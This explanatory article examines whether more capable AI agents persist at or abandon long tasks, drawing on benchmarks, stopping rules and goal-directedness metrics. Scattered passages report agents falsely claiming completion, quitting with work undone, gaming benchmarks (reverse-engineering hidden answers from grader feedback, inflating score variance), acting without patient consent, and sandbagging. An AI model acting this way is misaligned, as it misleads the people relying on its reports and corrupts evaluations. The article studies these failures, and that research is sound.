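# Do more capable AI models persist longer at assigned goals, or give up more?

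## What it means for an AI model to persist or give up

A language model is a computer program that learns from large amounts of text to produce text. Developers connect these models to tools for searching files, running code or filling in forms, then assign them tasks that take dozens or hundreds of steps. Long tasks bring setbacks, such as a search that finds nothing, a test that fails or a clinic that does not answer the phone. Persistence means continuing to work on an assigned task after such setbacks while time and other resources remain.

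More capable models might persist longer because they have more ideas left to try, or give up sooner because they can tell earlier that a task is hopeless. Someone who gives a model a day's work and gets half of it back would want to know whether the model couldn't do the rest or gave up on work it could have done.

### Agents, harnesses and budgets

A model on its own only turns input into output. An agent is a language model that acts through tools over many steps towards a task. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) gives the formula "Agent = Model + Harness". The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, prompts, memory and limits. In *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses*, Pan, Zou and colleagues (2026) also include the rules for when a run may stop, so the software can be partly responsible when a model appears to decide to quit.

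*Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring method), runs its agents in a typical loop. The harness assembles the conversation so far and sends it to the model, which replies with either a tool request or a final result. If the reply is a tool request, the harness runs the tool, adds the output to the conversation and repeats the loop, compressing the conversation when it grows too long. The loop ends when the model delivers a final result. Every pass therefore involves a choice between continuing and stopping, though usually nobody explicitly asks the model to make it.

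Small differences in the loop that runs a model can determine whether the same behaviour is a pause or an exit. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, publishes software for testing models. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.agent*, its standard agent works until the model calls a "submit" tool, and if the model writes a message without calling any tool, the harness prompts it to continue. If the submit tool is switched off, the same message ends the run.

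Harnesses can also change scores a lot. Pan and colleagues ran one model, GPT-5.4 mini, on command-line tasks under three versions of a harness, and its success rate ranged from 36.0% to 57.3%. The gap may narrow when agents have longer to work. In *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* (2026), where agents spend hours designing electronic circuits, five harnesses around the same model differed by 16 percentage points after two hours and by 6 points after six hours.

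A trajectory is the full record of one run, including the agent's reasoning, actions and results. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, distinguishes the trajectory from the outcome. For example, an agent may end a run by saying it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database.

Every run also needs a budget, which limits the steps, time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) it can use. UK AISI's *Setting Limits* recommends one because a model can get stuck on a task with "no realistic prospect of completing it". A run that hits the limit still gets a score, nearly always "incorrect".

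### How a run can end

A run succeeds when the agent completes the task and stops. When a run fails, the agent may admit it or report the task as complete anyway (false completion). The agent may also run out of budget while still working, or cheat by reaching a good score in a way the task-setter did not intend.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, used patterns in the closing message to sort 1,730 failed runs by eight families of models on simulated customer-service tasks. In 36% of the runs, the agent claimed an action that had not happened, such as a refund that it never issued. In 44%, it acknowledged that it could not finish, handed the customer to a human or asked whether to proceed. The other 20% were ambiguous. Human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200. False claims of completion made up 45% of failures in airline tasks and 47% in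 retail tasks, but only 3% in telecom tasks, where a simulated customer could check the state of things independently.

*BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models as advocates for patients, with tasks such as getting someone a walker through the right insurer. A verifier had confirmed that each of the 47 cases had a solution, and each run allowed 150 actions. Of 1,974 runs, 1,053 fell short of the required outcomes. In 744 of those, or 71%, the agent closed the case with required work open, while only 219 reached the action limit. Just 3% of these early finishes contained no substantive operation, so few agents had quit at the start. Of the 717 closing reports that clearly claimed completion, 32% came from unfinished runs, though this figure is rough because the first two reviewers of the reports agreed only moderately.

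The harness determines how an agent can end a run. In *Done, But Not Sure* (2026), which tests agents in simulated physical surroundings, the agent ends a run by filing a report with a status and a justification. In *WorldLeague* (2026), a benchmark of physical tasks for models that process images, a run ends only when the agent declares the task complete or the budget runs out. Its agents made 279 final declarations, of which 41 followed real success. Some of the other 238 may have come from agents that thought they had finished, and some from agents that had run out of ideas and had no other way to stop. Advani found an extreme case in older data, from models released before 2025, in which two of the four agent designs always recorded "success" when they finished, regardless of the outcome.

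Among these endings, an admitted failure with budget left counts as giving up, in the plain sense that the agent chose to stop with the work undone. It is premature stopping, and so a fault, only if more work would probably have helped. False completion is harder to classify. The agent stopped early, but perhaps because it mistakenly believed nothing was left to do, in which case it needs better checking more than greater tenacity. Exhausting the budget is not giving up, though an agent can use up its budget by repeating useless actions.

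A model that cheats abandons the task but still pursues the score. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in June 2025 that it was seeing increasingly clear examples of models trying to "cheat" their way to impossibly high scores. Whether a model has cheated depends on what the task-setter wanted. Anthropic describes a Claude model that failed a flight-booking test as written because it had found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better. Breaking rules also does not always save effort. In 254 of Vasudevan and colleagues' runs, the agent reached every required outcome but broke a procedural rule on the way, most often by acting without the patient's consent. These runs took an average of six more steps than valid runs by the same model on the same case.

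A model may also hold back on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Such a run can end in any of the ways above except success.

Even when an agent clearly stops early, we do not know what it could have done by continuing. When Vasudevan and colleagues gave two of their models a verified route through each case, the share of runs that passed every check rose from 29.8% to 91.5% for one and from 44.0% to 97.2% for the other. The models could carry out a plan but had trouble finding one. The experiment does not show whether they would have found one if they had used their remaining actions.

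### Three meanings of "more capable"

Capability is what a model can do when it makes full use of its abilities, while goal-directedness is how much of that ability it uses towards a given goal. A claim that one model is more capable than another may mean that it is larger, newer, or the same model with more reasoning effort.

A model's size is its number of parameters, the values set during training. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), models carried out a simple task over many turns after being given the knowledge and plan they needed. Nearly all were close to perfect on the first step. Larger models stayed accurate for significantly more turns than smaller ones, but even the best, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. *Staying on Task* (2026) found a much smaller advantage for larger models on long, exhaustive tasks. At the greatest length, a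 model with 122 billion parameters scored 0.441, only 0.030 above a related model with 35 billion. These experiments measure how long a model stays accurate, which is necessary for useful persistence, but they do not test whether it chooses to continue.

A newer model may differ from its predecessor in size, training and usual reasoning effort, and may also run in a new harness. The best-known trend is the growth in METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person needs. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, cautions that this growth describes successive generations of models and is not a law about how reliability scales within a fixed model or harness. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* finds that progress on several measures sped up around 2024, when the first reasoning models came out.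 These models are trained to write out a long line of thought before they answer, so part of the difference between newer and older models since then is that newer ones think for longer.

Reasoning effort, the number of tokens a model spends on thought, is partly adjustable, typically in steps from none or low up to max. Comparing these settings offers the cleanest test because the model stays the same. *Long-Horizon Analog Design Bench* compared five settings of one model and found a direct link between effort and persistence. After the second hour, the pass rate rose by 10 and 6 percentage points at the two highest settings but did not rise at the three lower ones. At the lowest setting, every run that was still unsuccessful after six hours had made its last change to the circuit in the first hour, so the agent had stopped exploring with budget left.

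Raising the effort level does not reliably improve results, though. *HEP-Ex-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on particle physics data analyses, ran Claude Opus 5.5 at four effort levels on one task. At low effort, no session scored above 11% of an expert's analysis. The averages at medium, high and max were 36%, 49% and 38%, but with three sessions per level, those differences could be due to chance. The max sessions cost about twice as much as the medium ones. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) adds that at higher effort a model often fails some tasks it solved at a lower setting, even when it solves more overall, partly because results vary from run to run anyway.

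A finding from one of these comparisons may not hold for another. Models that have made errors earlier in a run tend to make more, as if continuing the pattern. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) summarises earlier evidence that this effect does not depend on the model's size and disappears when the model reasons before it answers. Someone who compared only small and large models would therefore conclude that greater capability does not reduce these errors, while someone who compared only low and high effort would conclude that it does.

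### When stopping is the right choice

Judging whether an agent gave up too early requires a standard for how long it should have gone on. Under a simple rule from economists who study search, an agent should continue while the chance that the next attempt succeeds, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the value of the resources the attempt would use.

The difficult term is the chance of success, because each failure is evidence about the task. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, work this out for an agent that is looking through old records for a missing detail which may not be there. The same reasoning fits any task that may be impossible. Suppose the task has a 50% prior chance of being solvable, and that if it is solvable each attempt succeeds with probability p. A solvable task produces n failures in a row with probability (1−p)^n. An impossible one produces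 them every time. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the task is solvable after n failures is

(1−p)^n / ((1−p)^n + 1)

and the chance that the next attempt succeeds is p times that. Let success be worth 1 and an attempt cost 0.05. The table gives the chance that the next attempt succeeds for three models of different ability. An attempt is worth making while the figure stays above 0.05.

| Failures so far | p = 0.08 | p = 0.2 | p = 0.6 |
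|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.040 | 0.100 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.038 | 0.089 | 0.171 |
| 2 | 0.037 | 0.078 | 0.083 |
| 3 | 0.035 | 0.068 | 0.036 |
| 4 | 0.033 | 0.058 | 0.015 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.049 | 0.006 |

The weakest model should not start, the middle one should stop after five failures, and the strongest should stop after three. Ideal persistence rises with ability and then falls. It falls because a strong model would normally have succeeded by the third attempt if the task were possible, so the task is probably impossible. The middle model is likely to fail each attempt whether or not the task is possible, so it takes more failures to support the same conclusion.

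Even when it follows the rule exactly, the middle model abandons about 33% of the tasks it could in principle have solved, since 0.8^5 is roughly 0.33. The strongest model abandons about 6%. An observer who knew that the tasks were solvable might call the middle model a quitter, although it had made no mistake given what it knew.

The ranking also depends on the penalty for each attempt. Halving it to 0.025 means the three models should stop after ten, nine and four failures, so the model that should not have started at the original penalty should now persist longest. The number of attempts therefore does not by itself show whether a model persists as it should. That also depends on the penalty and what the model had reason to believe.

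Benchmarks seldom penalize extra attempts. In the patient-advocacy cases, an agent could take up to 150 actions, and its score did not depend on how many it used. Taken literally, the rule would require an agent in those cases to continue until the limit as long as it had any chance of success, which makes the 744 early finishes look worse. But some actions, such as sending records to the wrong party, could not be undone, so trying again risked lasting harm.

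The worked example treats every attempt as a fresh draw with the same p, but a real agent can learn from a failed attempt and do better on the next. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) makes the related point that a rule based only on the next step leaves out the value of what that step may reveal. This doesn't matter in the example, where the chance of success can only fall, but on a real task an attempt with poor odds may be worth making for the information. Wang and colleagues also assume that the agent knows or can estimate its chances. An agent that overestimates p will start tasks it should leave alone, and it may never start if its estimate is too low.

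An agent can usually do something other than continue or quit. Wang and colleagues let it ask a person for the missing detail, so the right number of searches before asking depends on the penalty for interrupting that person. In their numerical example, each search carries a penalty of 0.1, and there is a 60% chance that the detail is in the records. The agent should ask at once if the penalty for interrupting is 1.5 or less, after one failed search if it is 3, after three if it is 8, and after six if it is 60.

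## How benchmark scores mix persistence with ability

Benchmarks usually report the share of tasks an agent completed, which depends on both its chance of success per attempt and the number of attempts it makes. They rarely report either of those quantities.

### The attempts formula

Suppose a model succeeds at each attempt with probability p and makes up to n attempts at a task. It fails overall only if every attempt fails, which happens with probability (1−p)^n, so

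success rate = 1 − (1−p)^n

Suppose a weaker model has a 10% chance of success on each attempt and tries up to ten times, while a stronger model has a 20% chance but quits after four. The weaker model would score higher, 65% to 59%, because it makes more attempts. If the stronger model also tried up to ten times, it would score 89%.

| | Up to 4 attempts | Up to 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model (p = 0.10) | 34% | 65% |
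| Stronger model (p = 0.20) | 59% | 89% |

A benchmark that let both models stop at any point would give only the 65% and 59% scores, which are not enough to work out the rest of the table.

Counting the attempts in each run doesn't solve the problem, because a model also stops when it succeeds. If both models gave up only after ten failed attempts, the weaker one would make 6.5 attempts on average and the stronger one 4.5. The stronger model would look less persistent only because it succeeded sooner.

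The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but they may not be, for instance because the model can't solve some tasks at all. Suppose the weaker model's 0.10 is an average over two equally common kinds of task, one that it solves with probability 0.20 per attempt and one that it can never solve. Ten attempts then give a success rate of 45% instead of 65%, because more attempts don't help with the second kind. If an agent learns from its failures, the formula instead underestimates its success rate over repeated attempts.

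The formula also assumes that a model recognises success. An agent that checks its work badly gains little from persistence, because it may accept a wrong result and stop. Suppose each model accepts 20% of its wrong results and ends the run there. With up to ten attempts, the weaker model's success rate falls from 65% to 34%, and further attempts could not raise it above 36%. The stronger model scores 46% with up to four attempts and 55% with up to ten, so the six extra attempts add 9 percentage points instead of 30. The stronger model also now leads on the original benchmark, by 46% to 34%.

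### Budget caps

A token cap can end a run before the agent gives up, so some runs that a benchmark records as failures might have succeeded with more tokens.

UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) measured how much these caps matter by raising the token budget step by step on tasks in cybersecurity, software engineering, mathematics, academic subjects and healthcare. In the institute's own suite of narrow cyber tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only with budgets of at least 10 million tokens, and some tasks took up to 50 million. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software engineering benchmarks. Performance on mathematics and academic questions rose by about 22% with budgets of up to 5 million tokens.

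A token cap is most likely to cut an agent off on the longest tasks, where persistence should matter most. For each of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, UK AISI compared the time a skilled person takes with the fewest tokens any agent had needed. Tasks that take a person twice as long needed about 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens (a power law with an exponent of roughly 0.7 to 1.0). No model completed The Last Ones, a simulated attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

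The token budget also changes how fast AI seems to improve. UK AISI estimates the length of cyber tasks, measured by how long they take humans, that a model completes 80% of the time. For the best current models, this was roughly 2 hours with a budget of 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper at the larger budget, so the doubling time was more than a third shorter.

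Newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones, perhaps because they persist longer or because they do more with each token. UK AISI found that newer models solved some tasks with fewer tokens, which supports the second explanation. Extra tokens can also be used for several separate attempts instead of one long run, in which case the evaluator starts each new attempt and the agent itself may not be persistent. The larger budgets allowed successes that the old caps had prevented, but the results don't show how much of the gain came from agents choosing to continue.

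Extra tokens made little difference on HealthBench, the healthcare benchmark, where every model's performance levelled off within its usual budget. UK AISI explains this by saying that more compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. This fits the worked example, in which more attempts do little to help a model that can't tell right results from wrong ones.

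### What twelve hours of work add

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou, Qin and colleagues, 2026) gave agents much longer to work than most benchmarks do. Its 134 tasks include rebuilding software, analysing scientific data and proving theorems, and they take human experts an average of 57 hours. Each run lasted 12 hours, whereas most tasks in AutoLab, a similar benchmark, run for two to four. Agents could repeatedly submit work to a separate judging program, which returned scores or other feedback. Zhu and colleagues tested five models, with three runs per task, and recorded each agent's best score so far on a scale from 0 to 100.

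| Model | After 2 hours | After 6 hours | After 12 hours | Gain after hour 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 48.1 | 51.3 | 12.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 36.8 | 44.5 | 48.4 | 11.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 29.7 | 36.5 | 39.3 | 9.6 |
| GLM-5.1 | 26.0 | 32.9 | 37.4 | 11.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.3 | 29.0 | 31.0 | 7.7 |

Every model kept improving, but more slowly over time. The gap between the best and worst models was 15.7 points after two hours and 20.3 after twelve, so most of the best model's lead came early. GLM-5.1 gained nearly as much after the second hour as the two strongest models did. GPT-5.4 had more service interruptions late in its runs, which may have held it back.

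Averaged over all tasks, each model's score closely followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where t is the time worked, S_max is the ceiling that the score approaches, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how steep the rise is. Curves fitted to the first 6.5 hours predicted the rest of the 12 hours with a typical error below one point. Individual tasks were much less regular, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. An agent on a plateau therefore can't conclude that it has reached its limit, and the smooth average won't tell it whether a jump is coming.

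To explain the curve, Zhu and colleagues treat a task as many small parts, where each solved part helps the agent solve others. If x is the share of the attainable score that the agent has reached, then

dx / d(log t) = βx(1−x)

Progress on this logarithmic scale is slow at first because the agent has little to build on, fastest at the halfway point, and slow again when little is left to solve. Other S-shaped curves fit the data almost as well, so the fit alone doesn't show that this explanation is right.

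In a separate experiment on 17 tasks, Zhu and colleagues tested more directly whether earlier work helps. They compared one continuous 12-hour run by Claude Opus 4.8 with the best of six two-hour runs, each starting from scratch. The continuous run averaged 43.0, and the best of the six shorter runs averaged 36.1. The attempts formula treats every attempt as a fresh start, so it would have understated the value of continuing here.

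*EdgeBench* measures what agents achieve when software keeps them working. Its harness resumed runs after crashes and used a "stop hook" to prevent agents from ending their runs early. The results therefore don't show whether the agents would have continued by choice.

It also offers a rough way to tell whether gains come from better attempts or more attempts. Zhu and colleagues measured how much each model improved in two hours on 18 tasks where models had similar scores on their first attempt. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, improved about eight times as much as GPT-5-Codex, released in September 2025. Newer GPT models made more submissions, but newer models in other families did not consistently do so. Later models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements. This roughly corresponds to p rising more consistently than n in the formula, though a submission may be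 a small revision instead of a whole new attempt. In the 12-hour runs, Claude Opus 4.8 finished ahead of GPT-5.5 despite submitting less often. Weaker agents more often kept exploring directions that feedback had already ruled out.

### Scoring, harnesses and training

Under pass-or-fail scoring, an agent that quits in the first minute gets the same zero as one that completes nine-tenths of the task. In one *EdgeBench* run, GPT-5.5 spent 12 hours reconstructing a gravitational-wave signal from detector data. Only 27 of its 224 submissions raised its best score by at least 0.1 points, but together the improvements took the score from 42.8 to 67.0. With a pass mark of 70, this run would have counted the same as one that quit after the first submission.

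Partial scores show such progress, but keeping the best of many scores can reward luck. While developing the benchmark, Zhu and colleagues found an agent that had deliberately made its results more variable in the game NetHack. Its best score over 311 submissions was 1,501, and its average was 484. Persistence can also help an agent cheat. On a fluid dynamics task, another agent used the errors reported for more than 400 submissions to work out the hidden answers, then scored a perfect 1.000 with a lookup table. The best submission based on physics scored 0.165. The developers revised or excluded the affected tasks, but agents can exploit any benchmark that gives detailed feedback on repeated attempts in similar ways.

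A single harness may suit some models better than others. In a smaller test on 14 tasks, a mode that kept a written goal active throughout the run raised GPT-5.4's average by 5.7 points and GPT-5.5's by only 0.5. Using different harnesses can also skew comparisons. In *EdgeBench*, the GPT models ran in one harness and the other models in another, so a gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 may partly reflect the software. Memory settings also affect scores. When Zhu and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.8 keep up to 1 million tokens in view instead of 200,000, it scored 5.8 points higher after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve.

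Comparisons between model generations also reflect changes in post-training, the training a model receives after it has learned from large amounts of text. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), reinforcement learning has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where software can check solutions. This training, which rewards a model for good results, could raise p by teaching better methods, or raise n by rewarding runs that continued until the checks passed. Readers can't tell from a higher score which of these happened, and a habit of continuing until the tests pass may not carry over to work that has no tests.

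Finally, long runs can result from competence, so even if successful runs tend to be longer, persistence may not have caused the success. An agent that gets the first part of a task right has a second part to work on, while one that damages its files early may have nothing useful left to do. Difficult tasks also take many steps even when everything goes well, as UK AISI's figures for the cheapest successful runs show. On easier tasks, competence can instead shorten runs, because able agents finish quickly. Run length could therefore rise or fall with ability even if every model were equally willing to continue.

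### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is easy to mistake for the length of time that an agent can keep working. It is actually a measure of task difficulty. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation first estimates how long a human expert takes to complete each task. For each agent, it then fits a curve that predicts the probability of success from the human time. The curve can take the form

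P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the human time, b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. The agent's own working time does not appear in the formula, so an agent with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in far less time.

In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

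A model's horizon can grow this much even if the model is no more willing to continue after a setback. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of human work. It completes a task of t hours with probability 0.9^t, which falls to 50% at 6.6 hours. If better training cuts the hourly risk to 2.5%, the horizon rises to 27 hours. Greater persistence could also lengthen the horizon by giving the model time to repair its mistakes, and readers couldn't tell from the published number which change was responsible.

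A long horizon shows that a model doesn't habitually quit after a few steps, because otherwise it couldn't complete half of all day-long tasks. But the horizon doesn't show why the model fails the other half. It could be making errors, exhausting its budget or stopping early.

Comparing two models' horizons is also difficult because the estimates are imprecise. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Very long tasks are scarce, and METR often has to guess how long a person would need for them. The trend is steadier than the individual estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), an independent analysis, found that doubling times changed by less than 10% under every variation tested, while a systematic error in the human completion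 times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3.

Time horizon estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR (2026) revised its task set, its estimate of the horizon's doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 to 89 days. Equal multiples of the horizon also don't represent equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

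### What a clean test needs

A test of persistence has to separate what a model can do from how long it keeps trying. One way is to test each model on each part of a task separately. If a task has five parts and a model completes each one 95% of the time, it should complete the whole task about 77% of the time. If it completes the whole task only 50% of the time, inability to do the parts doesn't explain the difference. Ability-adjusted measures of goal-directedness are based on this comparison. The model could also have forgotten earlier results or failed to combine the parts, so experimenters also need to check how the failed runs ended.

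Another control is to run the same model on the same tasks twice, once free to stop and once with a fixed number of steps. In the worked example, the stronger model scores 59% when it can stop freely and 89% when it has to make ten attempts, so it loses 30 points by stopping early. The 24-point gap between the two models at ten attempts comes from ability. These effects won't be as easy to separate in real agents, because an agent that has to use a fixed number of steps may fill them with useless actions.

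Experimenters can also wait for an agent to stop by choice and then make it continue from the same point. If the extra work often turns failures into successes, the agent stopped too early, but if it rarely does, the agent had probably done what it could. Telling an agent to continue hints that something is wrong, so experimenters should give the same instruction to agents that had already succeeded and count how many spoil a correct result. They should also give fresh runs the same extra budget, as Zhu and colleagues did with their restarts, to find out whether the gain comes from resuming the work or just from another try.

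Success can't cut a run short when a task is impossible by design, so experimenters can see how long each agent continues before it stops, cheats or runs out of budget. The impossible tasks should be mixed with solvable ones and look like them, or the agent may recognise them at once. A longer run still isn't necessarily better, because a stronger model can be right to quit sooner. Experimenters therefore also need the solvable tasks to measure how often agents miss a solution by stopping early.

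## Measuring how fully a model uses the ability it has

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues, 2025) scores a model's goal-directedness by comparing its performance on a whole task with its performance on the task's parts.

### The formula

goal-directedness = (actual return − random return) / (full-use return − random return)

The return is the model's result on the task, such as the height of a tower it built. The random return is what an agent would get by choosing at random, and the full-use return is what this model would get by making full use of its abilities. A model scores 0 if it does no better than chance and 1 if it does as well as it can. A score above 1 means the experimenters underestimated the model's ability.

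Suppose random choices earn 14 points on some task. One model earns 16 and could have earned 17, while a stronger model earns 16.5 and could have earned 18.

| | Random | Actual | Full use | Goal-directedness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 14 | 16 | 17 | 2 / 3 = 0.67 |
| Stronger model | 14 | 16.5 | 18 | 2.5 / 4 = 0.63 |

The stronger model would rank first on a benchmark, but it uses a smaller share of its ability. A weak model can score 1 if its poor result is the best it can do.

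### Estimating full use from the parts

Everitt and colleagues simulated the full-use return because nobody can observe it directly. In their simplest task, Information Gathering, the model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and must build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It doesn't know the heights but can measure any block. Each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. The model is told that repeated readings help and that it can take as many as it likes.

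The experimenters first gave each model the measuring job on its own. The model measured one block for as long as it wanted and reported a height, and they recorded the error. They then ran the following simulation 10,000 times:

1. Take the blocks from one of the model's real tower-building runs, along with the height of the tower it built.
2. For each block, draw an error at random from the model's results on the measuring job and add it to the true height.
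3. Choose the two blocks that now look tallest.
4. Add up their true heights to get a full-use return.
5. Add up the true heights of two randomly chosen blocks to get a random return.

Suppose the blocks are 9.4, 8.1 and 7.8 cm high and the simulation draws errors of −0.2, −0.3 and +0.3. The estimates are 9.2, 7.8 and 8.1, so the simulated agent stacks the first and third blocks and gets 17.2 cm instead of the possible 17.5. The formula treats that loss of 0.3 cm as a limit of the model's ability. If the model took one hasty reading of each block in the real run and built a tower of 15.9 cm, the further loss of 1.3 cm would count against its goal-directedness.

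The score covers a narrow range of tower heights. A tower of two randomly chosen blocks averages 15 cm, while an agent that knew every block's height would average 16.25 cm when choosing from three blocks and 17.5 cm when choosing from five. With three blocks, a 1 mm change in average tower height changes the score by at least 0.08, so small differences between scores mean little.

### Four tasks and eight models

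The other three tasks involve dividing all the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In Cognitive Effort, the model knows the blocks' heights and only has to name the best division. The experimenters tested separately how many divisions it could think of, how accurately it worked out the towers' heights and whether it could pick the best division from a list. In Plan and Execute, the model also has to build the towers, one move at a time. The software has a 20% chance of replacing a move with a random one and a 20% chance of adding an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to its reply. The Combined task is the same except that the model has to measure the blocks first.

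Everitt and colleagues tested eight models in March and April 2025: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They ran each model 30 times, with different random seeds, for each combination of task and number of blocks. All eight came out between January 2024 and February 2025, so the results cover an earlier generation of models.

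Most of the models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did best. They appeared to fall slightly short on the two tasks that required measuring, but the margins of error were too wide to be sure. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which Everitt and colleagues take as a sign that goal-directedness depends more on the model than on the task. Some of that agreement comes from overlap between the tasks, though, because two share the measuring step and three share the problem of dividing the blocks.

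Ability at the subtasks did not predict goal-directedness well. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were nearly perfect at building a given pair of towers in isolation, but they did no better than the other models on Plan and Execute, so their goal-directedness was lower. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash also made mistakes on Plan and Execute, but they built about as well there as they did in isolation, so their goal-directedness was very high. These results count against a simple rule that more capable models are more goal-directed, but the two highest scorers were also the two newest models, and eight models are too few to separate the effects of age, ability and developer.

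Much of the shortfall came from measuring too little. Every model took fewer readings per block when measuring was one step in a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one Combined run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more readings, then built a suboptimal pair of towers without taking any more.

Taking fewer readings can also be a sign of good judgement. In an Information Gathering run with four blocks, the same model measured each block once, then took three more readings of each of the two that looked tallest. It averaged 2.5 readings per block and built the best possible tower. The formula doesn't penalize this, because it scores the tower and doesn't include the number of readings.

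A long conversation might also make a model worse at measuring. To check, Everitt and colleagues had the Gemini models do the parts one after another in a single conversation before building. The models generally did better this way than when they received the whole task at once, so length doesn't fully explain the drop. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception, and got worse in some of the longer conversations. But a model led through the parts also doesn't have to decide when to move on, so the improvement could come from better planning as well as greater effort.

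### Falling towers and repeated readings

Everitt and colleagues compared their score with two simpler tests, which resemble the ones psychologists use to see how long people keep trying.

In the falling-tower test, a model has to stack 15 blocks. The tower collapses at a height set in advance, and the model can then stop or start again. The average height each model reached roughly matched its goal-directedness, except among the Gemini models.

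This is the study's most direct test of persistence, but the message after the collapse complicates it. The message tells the model that strong winds caused the collapse and are making construction "very difficult", and that it can stop. In a sample run from September 2024, an early version of GPT-4 Turbo stopped after its tower fell at five blocks, on the grounds that building might not be feasible in such wind. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its tower at 11 blocks, started again and stacked all 15. Neither model could have known that a second attempt could succeed. A model that believes the warning has a reason to stop, so the test measures how a model interprets the warning as well as how willing it is to continue.

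The second test counts how many readings a model takes when it only has to estimate one block's height. Each extra reading helps less than the one before. The median number of readings also roughly followed the goal-directedness ranking, except for Gemini 1.5 Flash. Everitt and colleagues used the median because weaker models sometimes got stuck repeating the measuring command, which inflated their averages. The averages followed the ranking much less closely.

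Results from newer models show how misleading such counts can be. *Explore or Confirm?* (Karim and Keon, 2026) gave five models a simulated laboratory with 160,000 candidate molecules and allowed them 60 noisy measurements. The models chose when to test a new candidate and when to re-test an old one, then picked the one they judged best. On an artificial set of candidates, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used between 75% and 94% of their measurements on re-tests, GPT-6.1 Sol used 44%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used 14%. All five picked worse candidates than a simple scripted strategy that used 24%.

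The three models that re-tested most still spent half or more of their measurements on re-tests when the readings were exact and repeating one could add no information, so caution alone does not explain their re-testing. A summary of past readings barely changed this, but a list of untried candidates reduced re-testing in all three models. Karim and Keon conclude that these models had run short of new candidates worth trying. A model may therefore re-test often because it lacks new ideas, or rarely because it relies too much on a single reading.

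### What encouragement changes

If a model is holding back effort, encouragement should improve its results even though it gives the model no new information about the blocks. Everitt and colleagues added "Really go for it" to the instructions for Gemini 2.0 Flash on Information Gathering. In other runs, they told it that its answer didn't matter. Its towers improved with encouragement and got worse when it was told the answer didn't matter, especially with five blocks. So prompting alone could change at least some of the gap between what the model was able to do and what it did.

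Everitt and colleagues report that the encouraged model still fell far short of its estimated full-use return. This is hard to reconcile with their finding that the same model came close to full goal-directedness on this task. They show the effect for only one model and one task, so it remains uncertain how much of the gap encouragement can close.

### What a low score can mean

The method assumes that a model knows how to put the parts together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach. On the three tasks with two towers, though, some models needed a hint that the first division they thought of might not be the best, so the instructions pointed out that the problem effectively requires checking every possible division.

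A second assumption is that small tasks take less motivation than large ones. If a model also cuts corners on the separate parts, the experimenters will underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness. In the worked example, suppose the weaker model could have earned 17.5 points, but its carelessness on the parts lowered the estimate to 17. Its true goal-directedness score would be 0.57 instead of 0.67.

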